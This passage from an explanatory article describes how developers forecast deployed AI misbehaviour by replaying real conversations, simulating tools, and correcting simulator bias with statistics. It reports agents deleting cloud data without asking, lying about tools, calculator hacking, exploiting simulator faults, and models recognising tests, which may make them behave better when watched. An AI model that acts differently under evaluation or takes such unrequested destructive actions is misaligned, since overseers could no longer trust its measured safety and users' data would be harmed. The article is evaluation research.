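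Most of the largest forecast errors arose because the replays did not match the conditions of real use. If they had matched perfectly, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause of the mismatch was generating replies with a different kind of software from the one that runs ChatGPT, a problem it has since corrected. Tools also make conversations hard to replay accurately, because a web search may return different results weeks later.

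A developer can estimate this kind of error before releasing a new model by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates of misbehavior with the real ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and found a median error of 1.5. It couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since making them.

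The effect of changed traffic can be measured only after release. It was modest for GPT-5.4, but a model with a striking new ability might attract very different requests. Traffic also changes while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. This variation is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available, though some of it may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also warns that its replay estimates reflect a particular point in time.

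### Can the model tell a replay from real use?

Replay avoids most of the clues that give away standard tests. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labeled 99% to 100% of standard tests correctly, and these ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Obvious signs such as exam-style questions seem to have given most of them away. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

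For a forecast, how often the model suspects it is being tested should be similar in replayed conversations and real use, so that any effect of suspicion on its behaviour occurs in both. This similarity matters more than a low rate of suspicion.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that GPT-5.2's written reasoning included remarks about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of the tests for deceptive scheming. A reply under the paper's forum version suggests that replays had fewer such remarks than real use because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen less often in a replay without simulated tools.

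These figures come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, so they can't show whether a model notices when the earlier replies aren't in its own style. A new model might notice this in an actual forecast, because it continues conversations in which an older model wrote those replies.

### When the model uses tools

Replay normally ends after one reply. Continuing the chat would require simulating the user, and in early experiments simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls within a single reply, and if it runs a command that the old model never ran, the recording doesn't contain the result. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so another language model has to act as a learned simulator and generate the tools' responses, as in ToolEmu.

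Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.5 played the agent and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could draw on four resources:

- the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same command;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
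- read-only access to network services.

When another copy of GPT-5.4 compared simulated runs with real ones, it judged the simulated run more realistic 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all four.

This result is much better than that of the audits with Petri, but it doesn't validate the forecasts. The team had refined the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might notice more. The win rate also barely changes when the simulator gets rare events wrong. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, and the simulator always responds in a way that prevents it. The forecast of serious misbehaviour would be zero, but the win rate would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, even if the judge recognised all those runs as simulated.

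The original run also helps least when the new agent does something the old one didn't, which is when new misbehaviour would appear. If most runs stay close to the original, the average win rate can be high even if the simulator does badly on the runs that diverge.

Comparing predicted and real rates of misbehaviour is a more direct test. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, the rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. OpenAI also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction didn't rely only on traffic from the old model.

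OpenAI later replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for such serious actions and Sol received 73, a difference far too large to be chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The replays therefore didn't match the original traffic as closely as in the chat study, though part of the gap may reflect differences between models, since the original traffic came from several. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra improved only because it suspected a test, though it could have had suspicions it didn't write down.

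### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, but outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When two models were compared, the one with the lower rate of misbehavior on WildChat went on to misbehave less in 64% of cases.

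*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. In the replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, even though the old conversations came from models that didn't do it. But for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they resemble an agent's work very little.

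Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the WildChat ranking nearly matched the Petri ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenes, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less favourable explanation, that common faults such as made-up facts largely determine Petri's overall scores. They don't know which explanation is right.

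### Faulty graders and rare harms

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can hide errors in the forecast. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 5 of every 100,000 replies in the replay and 20 of every 100,000 in real use, and the grader also flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000 in both cases. The reported rates are 55 and 70, so the forecast seems to be off by a factor of 1.3 when it is off by a factor of 4. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and would miss them if a future model stopped writing down its intentions.

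Detecting rare harms also depends on sample size. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, and a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of about 30 million. In its experiments, OpenAI didn't expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still uses deliberate attacks and other targeted tests for rare dangers.

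Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the unequal sampling. Suppose all failures of this kind occur in the 1% of conversations that mention passwords, and the failure rate among those is 1 in 100,000. Replaying a million of them would produce about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the rate for all conversations. But the researchers would have to know in advance which conversations are likely to produce failures. If a failure depends on an ability that earlier models lacked, there may be no old conversation that would provoke it.

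## How much real data must accompany the simulated results?

OpenAI could check its replay forecasts only after it had released the model. A developer who can run a few dozen real trials before release can use them to correct her simulated results. She runs many tasks in the simulator, runs a small random sample of tasks both in the simulator and for real, and uses that sample to measure the simulator's bias. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors published a general method for this kind of problem, called prediction-powered inference. Astronomers, for example, can use it to combine a few galaxy images classified by people with many classified by a computer.

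### Measuring the bias and removing it

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated tasks. The developer draws another 50 tasks at random from the same source and runs each one twice, once in the simulator and once on a real server. The agent succeeds in 78% of the simulated runs and 66% of the real ones. On these tasks the simulator is too optimistic by 12 points, so she subtracts 12 points from 80% and gets 68%. In symbols,

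estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ [y_i − f(x_i)],

where f is the simulated result of a task and y the real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first sum covers the N tasks run only in the simulator, and the second covers the n paired tasks.

The estimate is 68% rather than 66% because the 50 paired tasks seem slightly harder than the others. In the simulator, the agent succeeded in 78% of the paired tasks and 80% of the others, so its real success rate on the paired tasks is probably a little low too.

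The 1,000 runs add precision, which is a larger benefit than the two points. This gain depends on whether the simulated and real results agree task by task. Both columns below are consistent with the same success rates of 78% and 66%.

| 50 paired tasks | Results mostly agree | Results agree no more than by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 32 | 26 |
| Success only in the simulator | 7 | 13 |
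| Success only in reality | 1 | 7 |
| Failure in both | 10 | 4 |
| 95% confidence interval after correction | 57–79% | 51–85% |

The 50 real runs alone would give an interval of 53% to 79%. The simulator narrows it in the first case and widens it in the second.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this loss by giving the simulator a weight λ:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average on the N tasks − simulated average on the paired tasks).

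Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. Choosing the λ that makes the estimate most precise would give about 0.7 in the first case and close to zero in the second. The result is essentially never less precise than an estimate from the real runs alone.

### What a simulator is worth in real trials

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the estimate with the best weight:

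variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − r² × N/(N + n)].

Here σ² is the variance of the real results, and r is the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same task. With many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate approaches (1 − r²)σ²/n, so n real trials give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) real trials without simulation. The last column of the table assumes a success rate of about 66%.

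| Correlation r | What 50 real trials count as | Real trials needed for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 259 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 176 |
| 0.9 | 263 | 66 |

A mediocre simulator therefore saves few real trials, however many times it is run. A high correlation r is also hard to reach when each run either passes or fails. With success rates of 78% and 66%, r can't exceed 0.74, so 50 real trials can count as at most 110.

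Even a perfect simulator can have an r of zero. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task, a simulated run doesn't help predict the real run of the same task. The simulated success rate would be exactly right, but because the method doesn't assume the simulator is accurate, the developer would need many real trials to know that.

The r in the formula is the correlation between one agent's simulated and real results across tasks. Ma and colleagues and other studies of robot video models use a different correlation, which compares simulated and real success rates across agents. Suppose three agents succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of tasks both in the simulator and in reality, but the simulator is no better than chance at predicting which tasks each agent will fail. The correlation across agents is 1, while r is 0 for every agent. A developer who put a published figure of 0.98 into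 the formula would think her 50 real trials counted as more than 1,000, when they might count as only 50.

She has to estimate r from her own pairs, and 50 pairs give only a rough estimate. In the example where the results mostly agree, r is about 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.78. The 50 trials could therefore count as anywhere from 62 to 127 trials.

### Tests on cars and robots

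Luo and colleagues used a simulator to reconstruct scenes from recorded drives. Across 138 scenes at intersections, the simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 more simulated scenes let them estimate the average distance as precisely as they could have with 807 real scenes alone. More simulation would have helped a great deal, since with unlimited simulated scenes, the same 138 real scenes would have given an estimate as precise as one from almost 14,000 real scenes.

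In their test of a four-legged robot, however, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs added almost nothing to 200 paired ones. The team then trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They call their method SureSim. Their simulator was physics-based, but the same statistics apply to a learned one. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored every attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for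 a successful grasp. Each test used 60 paired real and simulated trials, plus at least 700 additional simulated trials.

| Policy and test | Correlation r | Average real score | Average simulated score, same trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Over 20% |
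| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | None |

In the last test, the simulated average was only 5 points off, but the simulator was useless for improving the estimate. The robot nearly always succeeded, and the simulated results didn't indicate when it would fail.

The formula gives r² as the share of real trials saved, which is 49% in the first test. The actual saving was about half that, probably because the team used confidence intervals that hold even for small samples, which benefit less from the simulator. To achieve even that, the team used the same random seeds in both settings and averaged 20 simulated runs, with slightly shifted starting positions, for each real run. In the second test, SureSim's interval had almost stopped narrowing after 500 extra simulated trials.

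*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) reports a case with 30 pairs and only 20 extra simulated runs in which SureSim did worse than the plain average of the real trials. The paper's own method gives more weight to real trials when the simulators clearly predict whether the result will be above or below the current average. Unequal weights can reduce the variance but can also introduce a bias, so the method helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs the bias.

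A developer may also want to add real trials one at a time and stop once the interval is narrow enough. With an ordinary 95% interval, repeated checking makes her more likely to stop at a misleading result. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines the betting approach with intervals that remain valid however often she checks.

### Simulated people: an informal check or a correction?

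In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for language models that stand in for people in behavioural research. In what they call the heuristic approach, researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one study and then use the model alone in related ones. In statistical calibration, researchers also collect answers from some people in the new study and use them to correct the model's answers, as in prediction-powered inference.

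Hullman and colleagues argue that resemblance to human results can't rule out a bias in the quantity researchers care about. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also showed a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

High accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In another study they cite, a model labelled 90% of items correctly, yet 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors depend on what the researchers are comparing. Suppose a simulated customer gives the wrong result in 5% of conversations with each of two equally good agents. If the errors always count against the first agent and in favour of the second, the second agent will seem 10 percentage points better.

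Calibration corrects such errors, but so far it has only slightly reduced the amount of human data needed. In a study of moral dilemmas, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that corresponds to an r of only about 0.35. Better models may raise r, but only up to a limit, because the same person often answers the same question differently on different days. Hullman and colleagues therefore ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure the bias would be just as happy with the human data alone, and at an r of 0.35 many probably would.

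They consider simulated people less risky in exploratory work, such as choosing which of many study designs to try on real participants, but they want calibration when the goal is to confirm a hypothesis. The same distinction makes sense for a shop that tests a customer-service agent. If simulated customers only help the shop decide which conversations to try with people, an informal check is enough, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. If the shop will release the agent or advertise a success rate based on the result, it should give a random sample of the tasks to both people and simulated customers and use the comparison to correct the rate.

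### Which real trials can supply the correction?

The paired tasks have to be a random sample of the situations the developer cares about. If she pairs only the tasks that are easy to recreate on a spare server, she measures the simulator's bias only on those tasks. Luo and colleagues note that real test data are often skewed the other way, toward interesting or dangerous situations, because testers look for them.

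The extra simulated tasks have to come from the same mix as well. Badithela and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of 3D models because they had only about 120 real objects. In the second test, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired trials and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the correction lowers the estimate from the average real score of 0.83 to about 0.78. This makes the estimate more accurate if the extra objects are a larger sample of the same kind, but less accurate if they are a harder kind.

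A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but not invalid, provided that its builders did not use the paired trials to train or tune it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states this condition for predictions in general. Suppose the builders adjust the simulator until it gives the correct 66% on the 50 paired tasks, but it still gives 80% on all the others. The measured bias is then zero, so the correction leaves the estimate at 80%.

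A correction measured on one agent may also be wrong for the next. Badithela and colleagues point out that the gap between simulation and reality can vary with the policy, the task, the scoring and the conditions. Suppose the developer trains a second agent in her simulator, and the agent learns to exploit a fault in the simulation. It succeeds in 90% of simulated tasks and 60% of real ones. If she reuses the old correction of 12 points, she will estimate a real success rate of 78%, which is 18 points too high.

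She therefore needs new pairs for each agent, but she can still use the old ones. Luo and colleagues learn their conversion from simulated to real results partly from other kinds of driving scenes, which doesn't use up any pairs from the scenes of interest. The developer could similarly learn a conversion from the pairs for her old agents and use the new pairs only to measure the remaining error.

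### Rare harms leave nothing to pair

Suppose the developer runs 3,000 paired tasks and the agent never deletes a customer's records in either the simulated or the real setting. Every paired difference is then zero, so the usual formulas give a correction of zero with a standard error of zero, as if the simulator were certainly right.

The real trials justify much less confidence. If n independent trials produce no harm, they show with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 3/n, which is why a limit of 1 in 100,000 took 300,000 clean runs. For 3,000 clean real trials, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. Another million simulated runs without a deletion wouldn't lower that limit, because they don't measure how often the simulator misses real deletions. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, using a slightly stricter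 two-sided interval, so a robot that succeeded every time could still fail about one time in six.

The simulator can at least help the developer choose where to run her real trials, much as OpenAI's researchers proposed replaying more of the conversations where failures are likely. Suppose every simulated deletion happens in the 1% of tasks that start with a nearly full disk. If she ran 3,000 real trials on such tasks and saw no deletions, that would show that these tasks add at most about 1 in 100,000 to the overall deletion rate. But she would have no real trials from the other 99% of tasks, where the agent may cause harm that the simulator never shows.
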